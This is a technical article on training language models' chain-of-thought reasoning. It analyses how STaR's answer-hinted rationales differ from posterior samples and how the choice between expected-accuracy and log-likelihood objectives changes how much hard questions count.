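# Answer-hinted rationales as a biased proposal in chain-of-thought training

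## Rationales as hidden variables, and the training loop that shows the model the answer

Large language models solve many problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice known as chain of thought. The text of those steps is called a rationale. To improve a model's rationales, a developer would ideally fine-tune it (continue its training) on thousands of good ones, but most datasets contain only questions and correct answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that paying people to write the missing reasoning is expensive, and that generating it from templates works only when a general solution is already known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, adds that human examples limit the performance of any model that learns by copying them.

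The alternative is to let the model write its own rationales and treat them as a hidden variable, a quantity that stands between question and answer but that the dataset does not record. The statistical theory for fitting models with hidden variables is decades old, and it specifies exactly which rationales the model should train on. Practice often departs from this theory when the model fails a question. A common remedy is to put the correct answer in the prompt, ask for a rationale that reaches it, and train on that rationale as if the model had seen only the question. These "hinted" rationales (as opposed to "answer-blind" ones, written without seeing the answer) follow a different distribution from the one the theory prescribes. People still use them because they provide training data for questions that would otherwise provide none.

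### One question, five rationales

Call the question x, the correct answer y and the rationale z. A model that reasons before answering first writes z with probability p(z|x), then gives an answer that depends on both. Its overall chance of answering correctly is a sum over every rationale it might write:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw this in *Language Model Cascades* as a network of three linked variables (question, thought, answer), with the thought unobserved in most of the data. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) simplify it in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* by assuming that the rationale determines the answer. If z ends with "The answer is 19", the model's answer is 19, so p(y|x,z) is 1 for y = 19 and 0 for any other y. They argue that a good rationale should leave no doubt about its conclusion.

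In an invented example problem, Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 eggs and breaks 5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have? The answer is 19. Suppose the model can produce only five rationales.

| Rationale | Prior | Ends in | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19 | 0.15 | 19 | 0.75 |
| Three full boxes make 18, and the fourth has 1 egg left: 19 | 0.04 | 19 | 0.20 |
| 4 × 5 = 20, less the 1 egg left over: 19 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.05 |
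| 4 + 6 = 10, and 10 − 5 = 5 | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.30 | 24 | 0 |

The prior p(z|x) is how often the model writes each rationale when it sees only the question. The priors of the rows that end in 19 add up to the marginal likelihood, p(y|x) = 0.20. Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(z|x,y), the probability of each rationale given that the answer is 19, by multiplying each prior by p(y|x,z) and dividing by 0.20. Since p(y|x,z) is 1 for rationales that end in 19 and 0 for the rest, the multiplication removes only the rationales with wrong answers. The three that remain keep their old proportions of 15 to 4 to 1, so the posterior favors the ones the model was already more likely to write. The third row remains even though its reasoning is nonsense, because it ends in the right answer.

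A real model has too many possible rationales to list, but we can still sample from the posterior by generating answer-blind rationales and discarding those that fail the table's filter. This is rejection sampling, and the rationales it keeps are exact samples from the posterior. It is slow on hard questions because the expected number of attempts per success is 1/p(y|x), which is five for the eggs question and ten thousand for a question the model answers correctly with probability 0.0001.

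### Why the posterior is the right source

Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise log p(y|x), the log-probability of the known answer. What it needs is the gradient, written ∇, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises that quantity fastest. By the chain rule,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) ∇p(z|x) / p(y|x)

The ∇ skips over p(y|x,z) because that term is a fixed 0 or 1: whether a text ends in "19" does not depend on the parameters. Now replace ∇p(z|x) with p(z|x) ∇ log p(z|x), which is the same chain rule run backwards:

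∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z [p(z|x) p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)] ∇ log p(z|x) = Σ_z p(z|x,y) ∇ log p(z|x)

The square bracket is Bayes' rule again, so the gradient is the posterior average of ∇ log p(z|x). Phan and colleagues derive it in this form. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, arrive at the same expression by conditioning on the set of correct responses, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has it as a theorem, with the gradient as an average over successful attempts. (If the answer cannot be read off the rationale with certainty, the average runs over the gradient of log p(z,y|x) instead, so that the model also trains on the step from rationale to answer.)

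∇ log p(z|x) is the gradient that supervised fine-tuning computes when the text z is the target for the question x. So the correct procedure is to draw a rationale from the posterior and fine-tune on it as though a person had written it. In the egg example, three quarters of the training weight should go to the first rationale, a fifth to the second and a twentieth to the bad one. Among rationales that reach the correct answer, the weight depends only on how often the current model would produce each from the question alone, not on whether the reasoning is sound. If the rationales come from some other source, the average is in general the gradient of a different objective.

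Expectation-maximization, a method from the 1970s for fitting models with hidden variables, applies the same idea in batches. In the E-step, the trainer freezes the model and samples the hidden rationales from the posterior. In the M-step, the trainer fine-tunes the model on those rationales. The cycle then repeats with the improved model. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) sets out these two steps for chain of thought. The first gradient of each M-step is the one just derived. Later gradients in the same round are slightly out of date, because the rationales were sampled from the posterior of the model as it was before those updates.

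In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) built a working version for mathematics and programming problems. Their E-step samples many solutions per problem without showing the model the answer and keeps the correct ones, and their M-step fine-tunes the model on those. They show that alternating the two steps never decreases a lower bound on the log-probability of success. The guarantee assumes that both steps are carried out exactly, which is difficult for the E-step because it has to infer the rationales.

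### The same update from reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods maximize a reward instead of a likelihood. The model is the policy, a rule for choosing what to write, and the reward is 1 if a response's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, samples responses from the model, multiplies the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and averages the results. Wrong responses contribute zero to the sum, so the update amounts to fine-tuning on the correct ones. The average estimates the gradient of p(y|x), not of log p(y|x). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* observes that the estimators of these two gradients differ only in whether they divide by the number of all samples or the number of correct ones, though that choice determines how much hard questions count.

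*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each question and scores them against one another. Each response's weight is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of ten attempts at the egg question succeed, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct response gets a weight of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. GRPO also clips updates that move the model too far from the version that produced the samples, and penalizes drift from a reference model. Training with rewards of this kind can improve a model substantially without any written rationales. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a first version of the model, trained with 16 responses per question and rewarded only for correct answers and a required format, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics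 competition.

If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Answer-blind expectation-maximization stalls on such a question too, because it has no correct rationales to train on. Davis and Recht point out that no algorithm, however clever, will help if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, but the engineer usually has the answer key.

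### STaR, line by line

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, uses known answers to help produce rationales for training. It starts with a pretrained model, a dataset of questions and answers, and a few worked examples with rationales (ten, for instance). These examples are placed before each question so that the model imitates their format.

Line 1 copies the original model, and line 2 opens a loop. In line 3 the current model writes one rationale for every question by greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of drawing one at random. Zelikman and colleagues present the loop as an approximation to a policy gradient. They use greedy decoding to reduce variance, but concede that it may bias which rationales the model explores. For example, the model would answer the egg question correctly in a fifth of random draws, but if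 greedy decoding settles on the most probable rationale, the model adds 4 to 6, answers 5, and does so every time until its parameters change. A "failed" question in STaR is thus one that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, though it may still answer it correctly in some random draws.

Line 4 is the rationalization step. The model receives the question again with the correct answer as a hint, and writes a rationale in the same style as before. For multiple-choice questions, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option. For word problems, it is the answer in parentheses after the question. For addition, it is the sum, placed before the working, and the model must then write the working and repeat the sum.

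Lines 5 and 6 apply the correctness filter. Line 5 keeps the answer-blind rationales that reached the right answer. Line 6 keeps a hinted rationale only if the answer-blind attempt at that question failed and the hinted one succeeded. The second condition is needed because a model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the right one. The loop removes the hint from the prompt before adding a hinted rationale to the training set. The resulting example contains only the question, the reasoning and the correct answer, so nothing in it shows that the model had a hint.

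Line 7 fine-tunes on both sets together, starting each time from the original pretrained model rather than the latest version to avoid overfitting. The newly trained model then writes the rationales in the next pass, and the loop runs until accuracy stops improving.

Instead of giving the model a hint, one can sample more often and more randomly until it reaches the correct answer, as in rejection sampling. Zelikman and colleagues tried this by raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, and got worse models than they did without rationalization. More of the correct answers came with bad reasoning, and on addition problems the written working degenerated into gibberish. Drawing ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as drawing one. This evidence comes from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that was weak even at grade-school arithmetic. Phan and colleagues,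 sampling at full randomness from the stronger PaLM 2, also saw right answers with wrong reasons, but on most tasks these did not stop the model from improving.

The loop closely resembles expectation-maximization. Dohan and colleagues read lines 3 to 6 as the E-step and line 7 as the M-step. In their reading, the E-step uses rejection sampling and, where that fails, a "recognition network", a model that is given the answer and proposes a hidden rationale. Phan and colleagues accept this reading but call the procedure biased.

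### What the hint bought in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on CommonsenseQA, which has five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and on GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems. The figures below are percentages for GPT-J. "Questions used" is the share of training questions that supplied data for training the final model.

| Method | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Questions used | GSM8K accuracy | Questions used |
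|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples | 36.6 | about 0 | 3.1 | about 0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0 | 100 | 5.8 | 100 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 69.7 | 10.1 | 25.0 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 30.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised GPT-J's accuracy by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the 1,221 held-out development questions. This brought it almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times its size, which scored 73.0%. Hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the model also solved another 78.2% without hints, up from 69.7% when trained without rationalization. The filter is weak on this dataset, though, because a random guess passes it one time in five, regardless of the rationale.

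The gain on GSM8K was only 0.6 points, or eight questions out of 1,319. Hinted rationales covered 1.2% of the training questions, and the run with rationalization had twelve more iterations than the run without. Zelikman and colleagues say that rationalization made no substantial difference there. The absolute scores are now out of date, since two years later *DeepSeekMath* reported 88.2% on the same test for a seven-billion-parameter model.

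Rationalization had its clearest effect on addition. Before training, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, and did no better on longer ones. With rationalization, one pass through the loop raised two-digit accuracy to 32%. The model also improved on several lengths together, whereas without rationalization it made little headway on sums of one length until it had mastered the length below. Overall accuracy reached 89.5% after 16 passes, against 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues don't report what share of the rationales for this task came from hints, but because accuracy started near zero, almost all of the first round's data on multi-digit sums must have. Addition is also a forgiving case, because the prescribed working allows essentially one correct route and a slip in it nearly always spoils the answer, so the filter catches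 most bad rationales.

Later methods differ on whether to keep the hint. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several descendants of STaR that drop it and instead sample multiple solutions without showing the model the answer. Singh and colleagues did the same after preliminary trials in which rationalization sharply increased the number of solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Others kept the hint for problems too difficult for the model. For such problems, *SkillFactory* (2025) puts the correct answer in the prompt of a seven-billion-parameter model, instructs the model never to mention the hint, and discards any response containing the word "hint".

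STaR's discussion section begins to explain what the hint does. Zelikman and colleagues write that ordinary generation samples from p(z|x), while rationalization conditions on the answer and so gives access to another distribution that may be better to search. They use the same symbol for that distribution as for the posterior. But showing a model the answer in its prompt does not make it apply Bayes' rule, so the hinted distribution needs its own symbol, q(z|x,y).

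Zelikman and colleagues then suggest that rationalization "could be framed as an off-policy estimate" of expected accuracy, with the hinted model as the proposal distribution. An estimate is off-policy when its samples come from something other than the policy being trained, which here is the model that sees only the question. A proposal is a distribution used for sampling when the intended one can't be sampled directly. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) later described hinted rationales in the same terms. The standard off-policy estimate multiplies each sample by an importance weight, p(z|x)/q(z|x,y), to correct for sampling from the proposal, but line 7 of STaR does not include this weight. Zelikman and colleagues left the connection to future work, along with the question of when and why rationalization improves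 learning.

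## Two training objectives, and why hard questions drop out of one of them

STaR departs from the theory in two ways, which later accounts often conflate. It omits the importance weight, and its derivation starts from the model's expected accuracy instead of the log-probability of the known answers. The second departure has nothing to do with hints. When the objective is expected accuracy, questions the model rarely solves have almost no influence on training.

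### The same direction, a different length

Expected accuracy on a question is p(y|x), the chance that a single random attempt is right. Log-likelihood is log p(y|x). The chain rule links their gradients:

expected accuracy: ∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)

log-likelihood: ∇ log p(y|x)

For any one question, the two gradients point the same way and differ only by the factor p(y|x). Under both objectives, the right rationales to train on are posterior samples. If the dataset held a single question, the factor would hardly matter, and Davis and Recht note that the two objectives would then pose an identical problem. A real update adds up the gradients of many questions, and the factor determines how much each one contributes, which is known as difficulty weighting.

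The table below compares three questions that a model answers correctly with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. Its middle columns give each question's share of the total multiplier on ∇ log p(y|x). The GRPO column uses a weight of 1/√(p(1−p)) on ∇p(y|x), where p is short for p(y|x). *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives this as GRPO's large-sample weight.

| Chance of success | Expected accuracy | GRPO | Log-likelihood | Chance that 8 samples include a correct one |
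|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.9% | 89.2% | 33.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 33.3% | 57% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 33.3% | 0.8% |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the hardest question's share is about nine times what it is under expected accuracy, but still below one percent.

The shares compare only the multipliers, but the length of ∇ log p(y|x) also varies between questions. In a toy model where each question has one adjustable number, which a logistic curve turns into a probability p, that length is 1 − p. The easy, middle and hard questions then contribute 0.09, 0.09 and 0.001 to the gradient of expected accuracy, so the easy question no longer contributes more than the middle one, but the hard question still contributes almost nothing. Under log-likelihood, the contributions are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.999, with the largest coming from the hard question.

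The factor also slows learning on the hard question itself. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, analyze training as a continuous flow along the exact gradient. If the length of ∇ log p(y|x) stays fixed, the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to p² under expected accuracy and to p under log-likelihood. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 then takes 998 units of time under expected accuracy and 6.2 under log-likelihood. In their general result, the time to escape a low starting success rate p₀ scales with 1/p₀ for expected accuracy and with log(1/p₀) for log-likelihood.

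### A rare success has to occur before it can count

In practice, the trainer estimates gradients from a few sampled responses per question, typically 8 or 16 according to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). The last column of the table shows the effect of sampling so few. Eight answer-blind samples of the hardest question will almost always all fail, so with right-or-wrong rewards the question provides no training signal under either objective. An even chance of at least one success would take 693 samples.

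*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* derives exactly how much of the log-likelihood objective remains under limited sampling. Its method, MaxRL, averages the gradients of the successful responses and skips the question if there are none. With N samples, the expected multiplier on ∇ log p(y|x) is 1 − (1−p)^N, the chance of at least one success. The last column of the table lists these multipliers for eight samples. The hardest question's multiplier rises from 0.001 to 0.008, still well below the 1 that log-likelihood uses.

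The reason lies in a series expansion. Write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Then

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Expected accuracy is the first term alone. Averaging over the successes among N samples gives the first N terms in expectation. So with one sample per question, MaxRL is the same as ordinary policy-gradient training, and more samples bring it closer to log-likelihood. In REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce the noise in the estimate of expected accuracy.

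### How STaR loses its hard questions

Zelikman and colleagues derive the version of STaR without hints from expected accuracy, with the correctness filter corresponding to REINFORCE's zero reward for wrong answers. The factor p(y|x) determines how often a question reaches the training set, even though it doesn't appear in the code. If the model drew one random rationale per question in each pass, the question with a success rate of 0.9 would supply a training example in nine passes out of ten on average, and the hardest one in one pass out of a thousand.

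STaR decodes greedily when it collects rationales, though, so a hard question can drop out entirely instead of keeping a modest influence, as with the egg question, whose success rate is 0.20. Each collected question has one rationale, so fine-tuning gives them equal weight, much as log-likelihood would. That may be why Lin and Ie class STaR as a log-likelihood method, although its own derivation starts from expected accuracy.

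The second approximation is to take many gradient steps on one batch of rationales. Phan and colleagues found that the model then memorizes the batch. They ran STaR on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the final training loss for a whole rationale was below 0.06 on every task. At that loss, the model reproduces the stored text word for word at least about 94% of the time. Greedy decoding will almost certainly return the same rationales in the next pass, so questions missing from the batch tend to stay out of it. Most of these tasks had only 150 training questions, and Phan and colleagues suggest that the small datasets encouraged the memorization.

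### What the hint repairs and what it costs

Zelikman and colleagues introduced hints because the loop stopped solving new problems. With a hint, a failed question gets one rationale, just as a solved question does, provided the rationale passes the filter. The hinted rationale may even change the parameters more. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the model was already confident in its greedy rationales, so they produce a weaker gradient than hinted ones, at least in the first pass.

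The hint counteracts difficulty weighting but introduces proposal bias. For a failed question, the update now averages ∇ log p(z|x) over hinted rationales instead of posterior samples. This can change the direction of the question's gradient, whereas difficulty weighting only shrinks it, so reweighting questions against one another cannot correct the bias. Suppose the hinted model wrote the nonsensical egg rationale (4 × 5 = 20, less the 1 egg left over) half the time. The filter would let it through, and it would get half of that question's training weight instead of the twentieth it would get under the posterior.

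Correcting the proposal bias brings back the small weight on hard questions, which complicates Zelikman and colleagues' suggestion of treating hints as an off-policy estimate of expected accuracy. Multiplying each correct hinted rationale by its importance weight p(z|x)/q(z|x,y) removes the bias and makes the average exactly ∇p(y|x), provided the hinted model can produce every correct rationale. But ∇p(y|x) contains the factor p(y|x), so the hardest question again has a multiplier of 0.001. To keep its influence, the trainer must also divide by p(y|x), which means switching to log-likelihood. STaR's unweighted hints therefore both introduce a biased source of rationales and change the objective.

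### What Phan and colleagues held against STaR

Phan and colleagues mainly object to maximizing expected accuracy, although they are usually cited for the claim that hints bias training. The gradient of expected accuracy contains the factor p(y|x), from which they conclude that a model trained this way may "give up" on questions it can't yet solve. They therefore argue for maximizing log-likelihood instead. They also object to greedy decoding and stale rationales. They mention the use of a hinted surrogate last, as "a final, minor difference" that could affect the early stages of training and matters less as the model memorizes correct rationales of its own.

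Their introduction does call STaR a biased form of expectation-maximization, but the bias they name is that it underweights difficult examples when the rationalization step fails. On their account, a hint that works reduces this problem. Their own algorithm, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, even starts from hinted rationales and keeps them as a fallback until the model finds rationales without seeing the answer.

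*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* nevertheless credits them with showing that conditioning a rationale on the answer biases the learning signal. This has some basis, since their derivation requires posterior samples, and rationales from any other distribution will in general give a biased gradient. They also report trouble with a *trained* answer-conditioned proposal in a method they tried and abandoned. But their comparison with STaR can't isolate the effect of its hints, because the two methods also differ in how they decode and how often they refresh their rationales. The controlled evidence on hints comes from the 2026 paper's own experiments.

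The same limitation applies to the evidence for their main criticism. By the end of training, STaR could produce a correct rationale for 80.2% of the GSM8K training questions and 91.6% of those in BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 98.8% on both for their own method. Neglect of hard questions would produce such a gap, but memorization alone could account for part of it. The factor p(y|x) also describes STaR without hints, so it does not apply when the model fails a question but then succeeds with a hint.

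### Whether hard questions should count equally

Difficulty weighting is a fault only if expected accuracy is the wrong objective, and there is a simple argument for maximizing expected accuracy. A user who asks once cares about the chance that the answer is right. Raising the success rate on one question from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than one percentage point of accuracy there, while raising it on another from 0.1 to 1 adds ninety. Both improvements raise log-likelihood by the same amount, because both multiply the success rate by ten.

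Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, or any other increasing function of p(y|x), to plain accuracy, because a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under all of them, with every answer correct. They add that maximizing the logarithm is maximum likelihood in the ordinary sense only when a question has a single correct response. They acknowledge that the choice may affect the course of training and that the best one will depend on the task. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so these differences are most of what practitioners care about.

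The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* favor moving toward log-likelihood. On a million generated mazes, a small transformer trained with MaxRL on 4 samples per maze beat one trained for expected accuracy on 128. A 360-million-parameter language model trained on GSM8K improved faster at first under expected accuracy and GRPO, but MaxRL overtook both after about 30 passes through the data and reached a higher peak. With 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect checker, it also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct solution. *ANCORA* (2026), which uses the same estimator, reports no large or consistent difference between MaxRL's normalization and GRPO's in its early runs, though these were not a controlled comparison.

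Lin and Ie interpolate differently, multiplying the gradient of expected accuracy by p(y|x)^−q. Setting q = 0 gives expected accuracy, and q = 1 gives log-likelihood. They tested this on models given questions without instructions, whose estimated chance of producing the exact answer started at one in a hundred million or less. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce a correct answer at that rate. Their method instead has the model write a rationale without seeing the answer, then appends the correct answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. Every sample gets a score above zero, so the correct answer can guide training without appearing in the prompt.

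On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model scored zero with GRPO and with every q up to 0.5. It reached 30.5% at q = 0.75 and 21.9% at q = 1. The threshold depended on the model (the 8-billion-parameter version needed q = 0.85), but in most settings a q just below 1 gave the best single-attempt accuracy. Lin and Ie suggest that full log-likelihood does worse because its gradient estimates are more biased when successes are rare and because it fits errors in the answer key faster.

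Upweighting hard questions can also worsen performance on easy ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximize pass@8. Over five runs, pass@8 rose by an average of 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The gradients of pass@8 and pass@1 point the same way on each question, but their averages over all questions came to point in opposing directions during training. This happens when the gradients from hard questions oppose those from the rest and the pass@8 objective gives hard questions enough weight to determine the direction of its average gradient.

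The result carries over to log-likelihood only in part. Pass@8 multiplies ∇p(y|x) by 8(1−p)^7, which is less than a millionth for a question with a success rate of 0.9, so questions the model already answers well have almost no effect on the update. Log-likelihood multiplies the same gradient by 1/p, which is never below 1, so easy questions keep contributing. Expected accuracy also involves such trade-offs. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift among problem-solving strategies that questions share. It proves that once those strategies have specialized, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower the success rate on some question.

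Errors in the answer key are the more awkward problem for hints. A question with a wrong key looks extremely hard, since a competent model almost never gives the listed answer. Log-likelihood therefore amplifies the question, while under expected accuracy it would have almost no influence. When Lin and Ie replaced a fifth of the FinQA training answers with answers to other questions, accuracy fell by 6.3 points at q = 1 and by 0.9 at q = 0.75. STaR sends a question with a wrong key to the rationalization step, because the model's correct answer doesn't match the key, and then prompts the model for a rationale that reaches the wrong answer.

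## How hinted rationales differ from posterior samples

The posterior and the hinted proposal are both distributions over rationales given a question and its correct answer, but they condition on the answer differently. Bayes' rule takes the rationales the model would write without seeing the answer and removes those that end in a wrong answer. A hint adds the answer to the prompt, and the model then writes whatever its training makes likely after that text. In ordinary writing, a stated answer is often followed by a justification of it. The two distributions would be the same only if the model had learned to respond to a hint by sampling from the rationales it would write without one, excluding those that reach a different answer.

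### One question, four kinds of rationale

For a question harder than the one about eggs, everything the model might write falls into four kinds. A sound derivation works the answer out correctly. A lucky error contains a mistake but still arrives at the right answer. An answer-first rationale states the right answer at the start and then justifies it. The fourth kind is anything that ends in a wrong answer. The probabilities below are invented.

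| Kind of rationale | Prior | Posterior | Hinted proposal | Hinted proposal after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound derivation | 0.080 | 79% | 0.30 | 33% |
| B: lucky error | 0.020 | 20% | 0.10 | 11% |
| C: answer first, then justified | 0.001 | 1% | 0.50 | 56% |
| D: wrong answer | 0.899 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |

The marginal likelihood p(y|x) is 0.101, so the hint raises the success rate from about 10% to 90%, as intended. The correctness filter removes D with and without the hint, but answer-first rationales make up 1% of the posterior and 56% of the filtered proposal. Without a hint, the model almost never writes one, because it would have to guess the answer before doing any work.

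Bayes' rule raises the probability of a rationale only by dividing it by p(y|x), which is 0.101 here, so it can multiply that probability by at most about 10. The hint multiplies the probability of an answer-first rationale by 500, so the hinted samples don't come from the posterior.

### Why a prompt does not apply Bayes' rule

A language model writes one token at a time. To sample from the posterior in this way, it would have to choose each token with probability

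p(token | text so far, x, y) = p(token | text so far, x) × V(text so far + token) / V(text so far)

where V is the chance that the model, continuing from that text without a hint, ends in the right answer. The answer-blind model supplies the first factor. The ratio then favors tokens that improve the chance of finishing correctly. Suppose a rationale that opens with the right answer always ends with it. V is 0.101 before the opening and 1 after it, so the posterior opens this way with probability 0.001 × 1/0.101, or about 1%. The hinted model does so half the time.

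Computing V exactly means summing over every possible continuation. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* explains that it is easy to score a finished rationale but hard to compute the token-by-token probabilities needed to write one. It adds that prompting comes with "no guarantee of sampling the posterior accurately".

Two of its experiments illustrate the point. In one, a six-billion-parameter model received a prompt announcing a random integer drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, but its numbers over 512,000 draws were far from uniform. In the other, which is closer to the case of rationales, GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, had to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, with the ending in the role of the known answer. When prompted with the ending, it scored 0.081 on a measure of similarity to the original sentence. After training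 to sample from the posterior, it scored 0.184. GPT-2 follows instructions poorly, so a current model would surely do better from a prompt. But being good at writing toward a known ending doesn't mean that a model samples the sentences it would have written anyway, in their original proportions.

### The gap in the evidence lower bound

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, keep the two distributions apart. Their proposal starts as a copy of the reasoning model with the answer added to its prompt, so at that point it is a hinted model like STaR's. They compare it with what they call the true posterior by means of the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

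ELBO = E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) = log p(y|x) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x,y))

E_q is an average over rationales from the proposal q. KL(a ‖ b), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(a(z)/b(z)) over samples from a, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x,z) + log p(z|x) = log p(y|x) + log p(z|x,y). Subtracting log q(z|x,y) from both sides and averaging over q shows that the two forms are equal. A trainer can estimate the first form from samples. In the second form, the bound is lower than log p(y|x) by exactly the divergence from the proposal to the posterior.

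In the example, the unfiltered proposal has an ELBO of minus infinity, because a tenth of its rationales have no chance of giving the right answer and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The filter removes that problem. The filtered proposal, q̃, diverges from the posterior by 1.9 nats (natural-log units), all of it due to answer-first rationales. Since log p(y|x) is −2.3, the bound is −4.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.5% instead of 10.1%.

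Because every filtered rationale is correct, the first term of the ELBO is zero, and the identity splits the distance between the filtered proposal and the prior into two parts:

KL(q̃ ‖ p(z|x)) = −log p(y|x) + KL(q̃ ‖ p(z|x,y)), or 4.2 = 2.3 + 1.9

Exact posterior samples are also 2.3 nats from the prior, since they too exclude the wrong answers. Only the remaining 1.9 nats are proposal bias. Discussions of hinted rationales often don't separate these two parts. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, attribute the problem to the mismatch between rationales written with the answer in view and the answer-blind distribution the trained model has to use. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* similarly treats only answer-blind samples as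 on-policy. By that standard the posterior is mismatched too, yet conditioning on the answer does no harm to the gradient when rationales are sampled from the exact posterior, because those samples give the exact gradient of log p(y|x).

A trainer can raise the bound by moving the proposal toward the posterior or by moving the model toward the proposal. STaR's fine-tuning step does only the second. The average log-probability of the filtered hinted rationales is highest when p(z|x) equals q̃, so training pulls the prior p(z|x) toward the filtered proposal q̃. A flexible enough model, trained to convergence on these rationales for this question alone, would open with the answer 56% of the time without any hint. If it were trained on posterior samples instead, it would do so 1% of the time, though it would answer the question correctly every time in both cases.

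Even a single update looks healthy. Give each of the four kinds an adjustable score, and let the softmax function turn the scores into probabilities. One gradient step changes each score in proportion to its training weight minus its prior:

| Source of rationales | Sound | Lucky | Answer first | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | +0.71 | +0.18 | +0.01 | −0.90 |
| Filtered proposal | +0.25 | +0.09 | +0.55 | −0.90 |

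Both updates push down the probability of wrong answers equally strongly. The hinted update raises log p(y|x) about three quarters as fast as the exact one, so a plot of training accuracy would show little sign of a problem.

### What passes the correctness filter

The filter checks only the final answer, so it treats a sound rationale the same as one that reached the answer by luck or was written to fit it. Zelikman and colleagues give an extreme case from runs with some hints in the training prompts. Asked where Billy might have been while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was "train station". That was the listed answer, so the rationale would pass the filter.

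*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measures the difference on a larger scale. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote rationales for the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in the prompt, and the experimenters kept only correct ones. The rationales written without the answer are therefore close to posterior samples, except that the sampling settings favor more likely tokens.

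| | Answer-blind | Hinted |
|---|---|---|
| States the answer in the first fifth (answer-first rate) | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| States the answer in the first twentieth | 13.3% | 41.9% |
| Median position of the first mention | 59% of the way through | 30% of the way through |
| Median length in characters | 24,700 | 18,200 |

An early answer is only a rough sign of backward reasoning, because some problems can be answered quickly even without a hint. When the hinted rationale was answer-first, the answer-blind rationale for the same problem was also answer-first in 48.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% when the hinted rationale was not. The comparison also covers only problems the model solved both with and without the hint, whereas STaR uses hints on problems the model has just failed.

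The proposal also depends on the model and on the wording of the prompt. Across eight models, the hint changed the answer-first rate by between −0.2 and +26.6 points. Instructing Qwen3-8B to derive the result first and state the answer only at the end lowered its answer-first rate from 47.4% to 36.0%. The posterior does not vary with such instructions, because the model, the question and the answer determine it completely.

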